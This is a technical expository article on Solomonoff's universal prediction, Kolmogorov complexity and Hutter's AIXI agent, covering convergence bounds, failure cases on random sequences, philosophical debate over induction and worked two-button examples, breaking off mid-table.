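# Universal prediction from complete interaction histories, and the limits of universal optimisers

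## Histories, computable hypotheses and the universal prior

Universal prediction is a theory of how to forecast the next item in any sequence from everything that came before it. A universal predictor uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and bases its forecast on what those programs output next. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in the early 1960s. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to agents, meaning systems that act on their surroundings and receive rewards, and called the result AIXI. No computer can run the universal predictor or AIXI exactly, so they serve mainly as ideals for studying what prediction and action could achieve with unlimited computing power.

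Solomonoff wrote a first report in 1960 and published the full theory in 1964 in a two-part paper, "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference". Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace its ingredients to much older sources. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, William of Occam preferred the simplest one, and Thomas Bayes and Laplace made the first attempt to express inductive reasoning mathematically. Solomonoff added a precise measure of simplicity, the length of a computer program. Andrey Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1966) independently reached the same measure of complexity. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a measure of information and Chaitin an account of randomness. Their work grew into the field of algorithmic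 information theory, which Hutter combined with decision theory. Decision theory already specified the best action for an agent with the right probabilities, but left open where those probabilities should come from.

### Strings and interaction histories

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of symbols from it. Over the alphabet {0, 1}, 0110 is a string of length 4. The notation |x| stands for the length of x, and x is a prefix of y if y begins with x, so 01 is a prefix of 0110. Strings are enough for a predictor that only observes. A weather record can be a string with a 1 for each wet day and a 0 for each dry day, and a forecast is a probability for the next symbol. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that every problem of inductive inference can take this form. For example, predicting whether the next raven will be black means predicting how a record of observations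 continues.

An agent also acts, so its record has two kinds of entry. In each cycle t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to accumulate reward. The interaction history is the sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, with nothing summarised or dropped.

Take a machine with two buttons, L and R, a lamp, and a slot that sometimes drops a coin. The lamp is the observation and the coin is the reward. Three cycles might go like this:

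| Cycle | Action | Lamp | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | off | 0 |
| 2 | R | off | 0 |
| 3 | L | on | 1 |

The history after cycle 3 is L(off,0) R(off,0) L(on,1). Two buttons and four possible percepts give eight possibilities per cycle, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories of this length.

A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history. For three cycles, it must specify an action for the empty history, each of the 8 one-cycle histories and each of the 64 two-cycle histories. That makes 73 choices between L and R, so this two-button example has 2⁷³ (about 9 × 10²¹) different policies. Policies may also choose actions at random.

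An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Suppose that pressing L drops a coin with probability 3/4, pressing R drops one with probability 1/4, and the lamp lights exactly when a coin drops. Given the presses L, R, L, the percepts in the table then have probability 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/64. The environment assigns no probability to the presses, because those come from the policy. If the agent chooses each button with probability 1/2, independently of the history, the whole history has probability 1/8 × 9/64 = 9/512. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter also requires environments to be chronological, meaning that a percept may depend on earlier actions and the current one, but not on later ones.

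Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that read each other's output but have no access to each other's internal workings. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that this separation suits a chess program but is often false elsewhere, because a real agent runs on hardware that is part of its environment.

### Why the complete history is the input

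Most research on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, uses a much smaller input than the complete history. It assumes a Markov decision process, an environment in which the latest observation and the current action determine the probabilities of the next percept. This assumption is often reasonable. According to Leike, most Atari video games satisfy it if the last four screen frames are treated as a single observation.

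A hidden counter is enough to break this assumption. Suppose the two-button machine counts presses of L and drops a coin on every second one, while pressing R never produces a coin. The history in the table fits this rule. An agent that has pressed L and then R and an agent that has pressed R twice have both just pressed R, and both see a dark lamp and no coin. If both now press L, only the agent that began with L gets a coin. No fixed window of recent cycles is long enough to rule out such cases. For example, after one press of L and a hundred of R, the last hundred cycles look exactly like those of an agent that has pressed R a hundred and one times, but the next press of L still has a different result.

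One extra bit, recording whether the number of L presses so far is odd, would be enough for this machine. But only someone who already knows the machine can pick that bit, and it is useless for a machine that drops a coin on every third press of L. Any summary that takes the same value for two different histories, g and h, fails in some environment. One such environment has a random lamp and drops a coin with probability 9/10 in the cycle right after h and with probability 1/10 after any other history. Both g and h can occur there, and a computer can simulate the environment because h is finite. A predictor that sees only the summary must give the same forecast after g as after h, so at least one of those forecasts is wrong. In statistical terms, the history is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps all the past information relevant to the future, and Leike notes that general reinforcement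 learning has no simpler one.

If the complete history is the state of the world, as Hutter observes, then every state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime. Learning methods that average results over many visits to the same state therefore cannot work. Programs give the predictor another way to find what different histories have in common. For example, "every second press of L gives a reward" is one short rule that covers histories of every length.

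### Programs and their lengths

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, a finite table of instructions for reading and writing symbols on a tape. A universal Turing machine U can simulate all the others. For every Turing machine T, there is a program p such that U(p, x) = T(x) for every input x. In effect, U is a programming language. The theory uses one universal machine, called the reference machine, to measure all program lengths.

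The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

A string of a million zeros has low complexity. The number one million takes 39 bits to write in a simple code from Bédard's notes, including a marker for where the number ends, so K is at most 39 plus the length of a loop that prints zeros. A string of a million coin flips almost never has such a short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

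K depends on the reference machine, but only up to an additive constant. By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that K measured on U and K measured on V differ by at most c bits for every string. An interpreter for V, written for U and followed by V's shortest program for x, is a program that makes U print x. So K on U exceeds K on V by at most the length of the interpreter, and swapping the machines gives the bound in the other direction.

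The constant does not depend on x, but Leike warns that it can be large. An interpreter of 1,000 bits hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but it can outweigh the content of a string with a complexity of 40 bits. The theorem is therefore much more useful for long runs of data than for short ones.

### The universal prior

For prediction the reference machine takes a slightly different form, a monotone machine. It reads its input bits from left to right, writes its output from left to right and never erases anything. It may run for ever. Let its input be a series of fair coin flips. Solomonoff's universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output then begins with x. Any particular program p turns up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

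M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that the program would no longer yield x without its last bit, which stops the sum from counting the same coin flips twice. No minimal program for x is a prefix of another, so the sum cannot exceed one by Kraft's inequality, which states that Σ 2^(−|p|) ≤ 1 for any set of binary strings with that property. Bédard proves the inequality with a picture in which each program p corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with p. That interval has length 2^(−|p|), and the intervals cannot overlap if no program is a prefix of another.

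A toy machine with only four programs shows how the prior works. It is not universal, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Program | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0000… for ever |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0101… for ever |
| 110 | 1/8 | 01, then nothing |
| 111 | 1/8 | 1111… for ever |

Three programs begin their output with 0, so M(0) = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. Two begin with 01, so M(01) = 3/8, and only one begins with 010, so M(010) = 1/4. After 01, the probability that 0 comes next is therefore M(010)/M(01) = 2/3. The probability that 1 comes next is zero, because no program outputs 011.

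These two numbers add up to 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 is the share of program 110, which has stopped. This is why M is a semimeasure and not a probability distribution. A semimeasure ν gives the empty string at most 1, and the probabilities of the one-symbol continuations of x may add up to less than ν(x). Every universal machine has programs that stop printing, some because they halt and others because they compute for ever without printing again. Solomonoff also used a normalised version of M, which rescales the continuation probabilities so that they sum to 1. In the toy case, it gives probability 1 to the next symbol being 0.

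Every program that fits the data stays in the sum, as Epicurus wanted, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, in line with Occam's preference for simplicity. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, justify the halving by indifference, arguing that with no other information, neither value of the next program bit deserves more belief than the other. The resulting probabilities depend on the choice of code, as their example shows. If a box holds a carrot, an apple or an orange, and the code first separates vegetables from fruit, the carrot gets probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. A code with one letter per object gives each object 1/3.

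### What a computer can approach

Later results depend on how closely a computer can get to quantities such as M, and three grades of computability matter.

A function is *computable* if some program can output its value to any requested accuracy and then halt. For example, the probability that fair coin flips produce x, which is 2^(−|x|), is computable.

A function is *lower semicomputable* if some program produces lower bounds that rise towards the true value, though the process does not show how far away that value still is. M(x) is lower semicomputable, and Leike describes how to approximate it by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) each time a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls, but a slow program may always add to it later. K is *upper semicomputable*, because a search can find ever shorter programs for x and so lower the estimate. As *Embedded Universal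 Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, this makes 2^(−K) lower semicomputable.

A function is *limit computable* if some program produces a series of answers that converge to the right one, possibly after moving up and down, with no signal of when they are close. One example is the conditional probability M(xy)/M(x) that y comes next after x, which is the quantity a predictor needs most. The estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise as the computation goes on, so the estimate of the fraction can move either way. Suppose program 110 on the toy machine is slow and has printed nothing yet. The estimate for a 0 after 01 is then (1/4)/(1/4) = 1, and it drops to 2/3 when 110 prints its two symbols. On a universal machine, another slow program could push it back up. Leike shows that these conditional probabilities meet no stronger grade of computability. Limit computability is also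 the weakest grade at which an ordinary computer can approach the right answer at all.

### From programs to a mixture of hypotheses

M has an equivalent form that looks more like ordinary Bayesian statistics. The hypotheses are now all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, a class that includes every computable probability distribution, for example "each symbol is 1 with probability 3/4". Each hypothesis ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies it, and

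M(x) ≍ Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), summed over all such ν.

The sign ≍ means that the ratio of the two sides stays between two positive constants, whatever x is.

The forms agree because each contains the other. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν describes the output of some monotone machine running on coin flips. The reference machine can simulate that machine after reading an interpreter of roughly K(ν) bits, and random input begins with that interpreter with probability about 2^(−K(ν)). M therefore contains every hypothesis with at least its weight in the mixture, up to a constant factor. Conversely, M is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is one of the terms in the mixture.

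Dominance means that M(x) is at least a fixed fraction of ν(x) for every string x. Solomonoff's convergence theorem relies on this property to show that M's predictions approach the true probabilities if the data come from a computable process. Bayes' rule updates the hypotheses' weights as data arrive. If "always 0" starts with weight 1/4 and "fair coin" with 1/8, three zeros in a row leave the first at 1/4 and cut the second to 1/64, before normalisation. The odds in favour of "always 0" therefore rise from 2:1 to 16:1.

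Leike thinks the restriction to computable hypotheses does not leave out the real world, on the grounds that quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable in their current form and that no evidence points to an uncomputable universe. This argument depends on current physics, so a different physics could overturn it.

For agents the same construction runs over environments. The universal mixture ξ gives a series of percepts the probability

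ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), summed over all lower semicomputable chronological environments ν.

The double bar separates the percepts, which are assigned probabilities, from the actions, which are taken as given. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter describe ξ as the analogue of M for environments that react. Like M, ξ can also be defined from programs, in this case programs that read actions and print percepts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by the same two authors, notes that the two constructions of ξ are equivalent but need not give equal values.

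For the two-button machine, at least two rules fit the three cycles in the table. Either every second press of L pays a coin, or every third press of either button does. Suppose the shortest programs for these rules take 20 and 22 bits, and ignore all other hypotheses. The L rule then has four times the weight of the other. If the agent presses L twice more, only the L rule predicts a coin in cycle 5, so the mixture gives that coin a probability of 4/5, and the result eliminates one of the rules. If the agent presses R twice instead, both rules predict no coin and the weights do not change. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the mixture ξ.

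## How well the complete past predicts the next observation

Solomonoff's main theorem concerns a predictor whose forecasts do not affect the data. Suppose a computable probability distribution μ, unknown to the predictor, generates an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the forecasts of the universal prior M approach the true probabilities, and that the expected sum of the squared errors over the whole sequence is finite. This sum has an upper bound proportional to K(μ), the length of the shortest program that specifies μ.

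### Dominance

The proof relies on a single property of M, dominance. The mixture form of M includes the term 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), and none of its other terms is negative, so

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x.

If K(μ) is 100 bits, M gives every string at least 2^(−100) times the probability that μ gives it. This fraction, about 8 × 10^(−31), is the same for strings of any length. For the program form of M, the inequality holds up to a constant factor, which adds a fixed number of bits to K(μ) in the bounds below.

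Log loss shows what dominance is worth to a predictor. A predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that then appeared loses −log₂ p bits. It loses nothing if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2 and two bits if p was 1/4. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so the losses along x add up to −log₂ M(x) for M and −log₂ μ(x) for μ. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives

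−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

If K(μ) = 100, M's total log loss exceeds μ's by at most 100 bits, even over a billion symbols. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that a bound of this kind holds on every sequence, whatever produced it.

Any mixture that gives μ a positive weight w satisfies the same inequality with w in place of 2^(−K(μ)). Sterkenburg therefore doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the predictor works. But the preference does affect the size of the bound. No other lower semicomputable choice of weights exceeds 2^(−K(μ)) by more than a constant factor, so no such choice lowers the bound by more than a fixed number of bits.

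### Solomonoff's bound

Dominance compares the probabilities of whole strings, and the theorem needs a comparison of single forecasts. Relative entropy connects the two. Let x be the first n symbols, and let E[…] mean the average over sequences that μ generates. The relative entropy is Dₙ = E[ln(μ(x)/M(x))]. By dominance the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 2^K(μ), so

Dₙ ≤ K(μ) ln 2 for every n.

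Both μ(x) and M(x) are products with one factor per symbol, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per symbol. Write pₜ for the probability that μ gives to a 1 at step t, given all the earlier symbols, and qₜ for the probability that M gives to it. Averaging the term for step t over the two possible symbols gives

dₜ = pₜ ln(pₜ/qₜ) + (1 − pₜ) ln((1 − pₜ)/(1 − qₜ)).

If M were a measure, the chain rule for relative entropy would give Dₙ = E[d₁] + … + E[dₙ]. M is only a semimeasure, so it may assign a probability less than 1 − qₜ to a 0. That can only make the actual t-th term of Dₙ larger than E[dₜ], so the sum is still at most Dₙ.

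Pinsker's inequality then turns relative entropy into squared error:

dₜ ≥ 2(pₜ − qₜ)².

For two symbols, the proof holds p fixed and treats the left side minus the right side as a function of q. The derivative of this difference is (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls until q reaches p, where it is zero, and rises after that, so it is never negative. The two sides can be very close. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the left side is about 0.0204 and the right side is 0.02.

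Adding up the steps gives Solomonoff's bound:

Σ E[(pₜ − qₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ), summed over all t.

For K(μ) = 100 the right side is about 34.7. A step with an error of 0.1 or more contributes at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps in the whole infinite sequence is at most about 3,466. Other thresholds work in the same way:

| Error of at least | Adds at least | Expected number of steps, at most |
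|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 139 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 3,466 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 346,574 |

A sum with a finite expected value is finite with probability one, and the terms of a finite sum tend to zero. M's forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The proof places no limit on computing time, and K(μ) depends on the choice of reference machine.

The average total gap between two forecasts does not rule out a small chance of a much larger total. Hutter and Muchnik (2004) show in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* that this chance falls quickly as the total grows. They measure the gap at each step by the Hellinger distance, the sum of (√a − √b)² over the possible symbols, where a and b are the probabilities the two forecasts give a symbol. The probability that the total over all steps exceeds K(μ) ln 2 + c is at most e^(−c/2).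 For a source with K(μ) = 100 bits, the chance of a total above 89.3 is at most e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

### Counting wrong guesses

A predictor that must name one symbol instead of giving probabilities can name the one that is more probable according to M. If the source is deterministic, like a program that prints the binary digits of π, then μ gives the true sequence probability 1, and by dominance M gives every prefix of it at least 2^(−K(μ)). Each wrong guess means that M gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so M's probability for the true sequence so far at least halves. That probability starts at no more than 1 and never rises, so after m wrong guesses it is at most 2^(−m). Therefore m cannot exceed K(μ), and the predictor makes at most about 100 wrong guesses on a source with a 100-bit program.

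If the source is random, even a predictor that knows μ makes errors. For a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4, the best strategy is to always predict heads, which is wrong on a quarter of the flips on average. Let A be the expected number of errors for this informed predictor and B the expected number for M.

The two predictors' errors differ only on steps where they predict different symbols. If the informed predictor errs with probability e on such a step, where e is at most 1/2, then M errs with probability 1 − e, an excess of 1 − 2e. The informed predictor's symbol has true probability 1 − e, but M gave it at most 1/2, so M's forecast is off by at least half the excess. Solomonoff's bound holds whichever symbol's probabilities are compared at each step, so the squares of the excesses have an expected total of at most 4 × (ln 2 / 2) K(μ), which is 2K(μ) ln 2.

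On each of these steps the two error probabilities add up to 1, so the expected number of such steps is at most A + B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum is at most the number of terms times the sum of their squares. Hence

(B − A)² ≤ 2D(A + B), where D = K(μ) ln 2.

Solving for B gives

B ≤ A + D + √(4DA + D²).

For a fixed source the excess is O(√A), which means that it grows no faster than a constant times √A. If the program for the 3/4 coin takes 100 bits, the numbers are as follows:

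| Flips | Informed predictor's errors | M's errors, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 11,736 |
| 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,016,721 |

The guarantee is weak for short sequences but becomes strong as they get longer, with the possible excess falling from 60% of the informed predictor's errors to less than 2%.

### When the errors come

These bounds limit the number of errors but not their timing. For example, a source might print N zeros and then ones forever. Its program only has to specify N, and some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. A predictor based on M correctly predicts 0 for a very long time, then errs when the ones begin. The latest such switch among programs of at most k bits grows faster than any computable function of k, so knowing K(μ) is not enough to calculate a time after which there will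 be no more errors.

Rathmanner and Hutter note that after n ones in a row, the probability M assigns to a 0 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This probability does not fall steadily as n grows, because some large numbers have shorter descriptions than smaller ones. For example, a 0 is more probable under M after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are very small. The sum of these probabilities over all n is finite.

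A long history can make the guarantee for the remaining steps much stronger. Let K(μ|x) be the length of the shortest program that specifies μ given the history x. After n symbols, the expected total of all future Hellinger distances is at most (K(μ|x) + K(n)) ln 2, plus a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a source that repeats one complicated image of about a million bits. At the start, K(μ) is about a million. After one full copy of the image, a short program can specify the source by copying from the history, so K(μ|x) is small and few errors remain. If the source is about to switch to something unrelated, K(μ|x) stays large and the history helps little.

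### Sources that no program describes

The theorem requires μ to be computable, and without this condition prediction can fail completely. Build a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which M gives the lower probability, with ties going to the symbol that the predictor does not name. The predictor is then wrong at every step. No program can generate this sequence, since a computable sequence causes only finitely many wrong guesses. (Putnam's diagonal argument applies the same construction to computable predictors.)

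Other uncomputable sources are much easier to predict. Take a coin whose probability of heads, θ, is an uncomputable number. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s heads in n flips, and these forecasts approach θ. The rule is computable, so it is one of the hypotheses in M, and M's log loss exceeds that of the rule by at most a constant. The relative entropy of the true coin with respect to Laplace's rule is roughly ½ ln n over n flips, or about 7 after a million. M's total error therefore no longer has a fixed limit, but it grows so slowly that the average error per flip tends to zero.

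Rathmanner and Hutter state the general result that if some computable predictor performs well on an uncomputable source, then M does too, apart from an additional loss that depends on that predictor's complexity. The condition on μ is thus stronger than successful prediction requires, but the source must still contain some pattern that a computer can exploit.

### Failure on individual random sequences

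Convergence with probability one allows exceptions, as long as their total probability is zero. These exceptions might all be atypical sequences, such as a fair coin landing heads for ever. Martin-Löf randomness is the usual precise definition of "typical". A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every statistical test that a computer can carry out, including tests of long-run frequencies. Equivalently, the ratio M(x)/μ(x) stays below some constant for all prefixes x of the sequence. It is natural to expect M's forecasts to converge on every such sequence, and two publications contained proofs that they do.

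Hutter and Muchnik report that those proofs are wrong. They prove that some universal M fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence, even if μ is a fair coin. They start from any universal M and build a sequence α symbol by symbol. The nth symbol is 0 if adding a 0 gives a string to which M assigns probability at most 2^(−n), and otherwise it is 1. M assigns the first n − 1 symbols probability at most 2 × 2^(−n), so if adding a 0 gives a string with probability above 2^(−n), adding a 1 gives one with probability below 2^(−n). M therefore assigns the first n symbols probability at most 2^(−n). This is the fair coin's probability for them, so α is Martin-Löf random for the coin.

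Every infinite sequence can be read as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Let ν spread probability evenly over the numbers below α and give none to those above it. A computer can approach α from below, so ν is lower semicomputable. Wherever α continues with 0 and then 1, any sequence that matches α up to that point but has a 1 in place of the 0 lies above α. At such a point ν assigns probability 1 to the 0, although its probability under a fair coin is 1/2.

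Hutter and Muchnik then form the mixture M′ = (8/9)ν + (1/9)M, which is universal because it contains M with a positive weight. If the pair 01 begins at position n, ν assigns the string before it at least ½ × 2^(−n), and M assigns it at most 2 × 2^(−n). M′ therefore assigns the 0 a probability of at least (4/9)/(4/9 + 2/9) = 2/3. The pair 01 begins at a quarter of all positions in a random sequence, so an error of at least 1/6 recurs infinitely often.

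The failure extends beyond M′, which looks contrived. *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves that every universal mixture fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence. It remains open whether the same is true of universal semimeasures that are not mixtures. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends the failures from the fair coin to other computable distributions that satisfy a boundedness condition. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that all universal semimeasures do converge on 2-random sequences, which also pass randomness tests that can consult a solution to the halting problem. Hutter and Muchnik construct a predictor that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but it does not dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures.

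The failure matters little for actual prediction. A fair coin produces α with probability zero, and even on α the total log loss of M′ stays within a constant of the coin's. Dominance gives the upper bound and the randomness of α gives the lower bound, so losses at some positions offset gains at others, up to a constant.

### Whether this solves the problem of induction

In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what justifies any conclusion from experience. An argument that the future will resemble the past seems to need past experience as evidence, but relying on that evidence already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Rathmanner and Hutter claim that Solomonoff solved the problem of inductive reasoning in much the same sense as classical logic solves that of deductive reasoning. In *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Vitányi and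 Li call his theory "perfect", though they put the word in quotation marks themselves.

M can confirm general laws, which is part of the case for this claim. After 1,000 black ravens and no others, Laplace's rule gives the next raven a probability of 1,001/1,002 of being black. But it gives only 1,001/2,001, about one half, to the next thousand all being black, and zero to all future ravens being black. That zero remains however many black ravens appear, because the rule spreads its initial probability evenly over a continuum of possible proportions. M gives "all ravens are black" a positive weight from the start, so the law's probability rises towards 1 if a computable process produces only black ravens. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, counts this among the main advantages of Solomonoff's approach.

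Rathmanner and Hutter answer Hume's charge of circularity by arguing that their bound on future errors does not assume that the future resembles the past. If it doesn't, K(μ|x) is larger and the bound allows more errors. But the bound still requires a computable source, and Hutter concedes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that the arguments are probably not yet enough to convince the scientific world.

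Following the philosopher Colin Howson, Sterkenburg objects that computability is itself an inductive assumption. He also quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that nature, as far as he knew, does not share the computability restrictions of statisticians. Calling M universal in Hume's sense requires assuming that every sequence anyone will ever meet comes from a computable process. Current physics offers some support for that assumption, but only through an inference from past observations to future ones, the kind of inference that needed justifying. Solomonoff's theorem therefore justifies induction only conditionally. If a program generates the data, the predictor will learn to forecast them, with a known limit on the expected total error.

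The bound on log loss holds on every sequence, so it offers a way to drop the condition. Sterkenburg compares this to an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method can. Similarly, a mixture over all computable predictors loses at most a constant number of bits more than any one of them, even if the source is uncomputable. This answers the objection about nature for total loss, but, as α shows, it does not make the forecasts converge on every sequence.

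The mixture is not computable, so people cannot use it to make predictions. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations do not remove the problem, because different approximations do not always converge to the same forecasts.

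## Prediction when the agent chooses its actions

An agent needs forecasts for every action it might take, but in each cycle it observes the result of only one. AIXI uses a single formula to turn these forecasts into choices. Its forecasts for the actions it takes converge to the true probabilities, as in the passive case, but its forecasts for other actions can stay wrong forever.

### AIXI's decision rule

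Suppose the agent's life lasts m cycles and it has completed k − 1 of them. Hutter's rule for the next action is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

Here rₜ is the reward in percept eₜ. Each sum is over the possible percepts of one cycle, and each maximum is over the possible actions. "Arg max" means the action that reaches the maximum. In its program form, ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the sum of 2^(−|q|) over all programs q that print e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ.

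The calculation works through the formula from right to left. Only programs that reproduce the whole history so far contribute to ξ, and shorter programs have more weight. The formula multiplies the total future reward in each possible continuation by the weight of the programs that predict it. The last sum adds these products over the possible final percepts, and the last maximum picks the best final action. The same two steps then repeat for each earlier cycle, back to the present.

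For the two-button machine, two rules fitted the three-cycle history. Together they gave a probability of 4/5 for a coin in cycle 5 if the agent pressed L twice more. Every other pair of presses earns nothing under either rule. If the agent's life ends after cycle 5, the best continuation after pressing L in cycle 4 is worth 4/5 and the best after pressing R is worth 0, so AIXI presses L.

Sums and maxima alternate in the formula because the agent can react to what it sees. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 1/2, and in the next cycle action L earns one coin if the lamp was on and action R earns one if it was off. A plan fixed in advance earns half a coin on average, while an agent that waits to see the lamp earns a whole coin. The formula gives one coin because it takes the maximum over the later action separately for each percept. This requires a lot of computation, since with eight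 possibilities per cycle, looking ten cycles ahead involves about a billion futures.

Hutter considers the horizon, which is the number of cycles the agent looks ahead, to be the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. A longer horizon is not always better. In one of his examples, the agent has two buttons. Pressing the first button r times in a row earns no reward, but it makes roughly r² later presses of the second button earn a reward of 1 each. An agent with a lifetime of 110 cycles does best by pressing the first button about 10 times and then the second about 100 times. The longer the lifetime, the longer it is worth pressing the first button, and an agent with an infinite lifetime never switches to the second. It therefore earns no reward, even if it knows the environment exactly.

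Leike instead uses discounting, which multiplies the reward in cycle t by a factor γₜ chosen so that the factors have a finite sum. If each factor is 0.99 times the one before, the next 459 cycles carry 99% of the total weight.

### What carries over from passive prediction

The convergence proof needs little change. Suppose a policy π interacts with a computable environment μ. The probability of a history is the product of π's probabilities for the actions and μ's probabilities for the percepts. Replacing μ with ξ changes only the second group of factors, so in the ratio of the two history probabilities π cancels out:

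μ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) / ξ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) ≤ 2^K(μ), up to a constant factor.

This is dominance again, and the remaining steps are the same as before. Hutter bounds the expected sum, over all cycles, of the squared errors in the probability that ξ gives to the percept that actually arrives. The bound is the same as in the passive case, apart from an added constant. The policy does not have to be computable, which matters because AIXI's policy is not.

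Leike proves a similar result for rewards. For any policy the agent follows in μ, the expected discounted future reward under ξ approaches, with probability one, the expected discounted future reward under μ. The agent therefore learns how well it will do if it keeps following that policy.

These results do not show that the agent chooses well. The expected errors are averaged over the histories that its policy produces, so an action it never takes adds nothing to the total, however wrong the prediction for that action is. Hutter recognised this problem in 2000 and showed that AIXI's choices approach those of an informed agent, at least with a bounded horizon, if errors about untried actions never exceed a fixed multiple of errors about the actions taken. He added that some relevant environments do not meet this condition.

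Agents can also learn much less from a mistake than predictors do. A passive predictor sees the correct symbol after a wrong guess, but an agent that enters a wrong code on a keypad learns only that this code is wrong. If there are 2²⁰ codes and only one earns a reward, then whatever order the agent tries them in, there is an environment where the right code comes last, after 1,048,575 failures. A passive predictor makes at most about 20 wrong guesses on a sequence with a 20-bit program. Hutter concludes that no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend on K(μ) alone.

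Even for ordinary sequence prediction, where the reward reveals the correct bit, Hutter could prove only that AIXI with a horizon of one cycle makes at most about 2^K errors on a sequence of complexity K. He suspected that the true limit is proportional to K, and he could not construct a sequence that causes more errors than that.

### A trap that the agent never tests

For example, an agent might have two buttons and only two hypotheses about them. In world A, each press of left gives a reward of 0.5 and each press of right gives 0.9. In world B, left also gives 0.5 each time until the agent first presses right. From that step on, the reward is zero whichever button it presses. The agent assigns a prior probability of 0.4 to world A and 0.6 to world B.

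With m steps left, pressing only left earns 0.5m. Pressing only right earns 0.9m in world A and nothing in world B, so its expected value is 0.4 × 0.9m = 0.36m. If the agent presses left j times and then switches to right, it expects 0.5j + 0.36(m − j), which is largest when it never switches. Discounting scales both options equally, so the agent prefers left at every horizon.

Pressing left always gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds, so it never changes the agent's odds between them. The agent therefore faces the same comparison at the next step and makes the same choice. If the world is A, the agent predicts its whole history perfectly but forever gets 0.4 less reward per step than it could. After 1,000 steps it has 500 units of reward, while an agent that knew the world would have 900.

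Given its prior, the agent has made no mistake. By avoiding right, it loses 0.4 per step in world A and gains 0.5 per step in world B. Weighted by the prior, the expected loss is 0.16 and the expected gain is 0.30. The agent would press right only if its probability for world A were above 5/9, and pressing left can never raise that probability.

The result changes if world B has no trap, so that pressing right there gives no reward but pressing left afterwards still gives 0.5. The agent can then learn which world it is in by pressing right once, and it forgoes at most 0.5 in reward by doing so. The expected total reward from trying right first is 0.4 × 0.9m + 0.6 × 0.5(m − 1), or 0.66m − 0.3.

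| Steps left | Only left | Right first, with the trap | Right first, without the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
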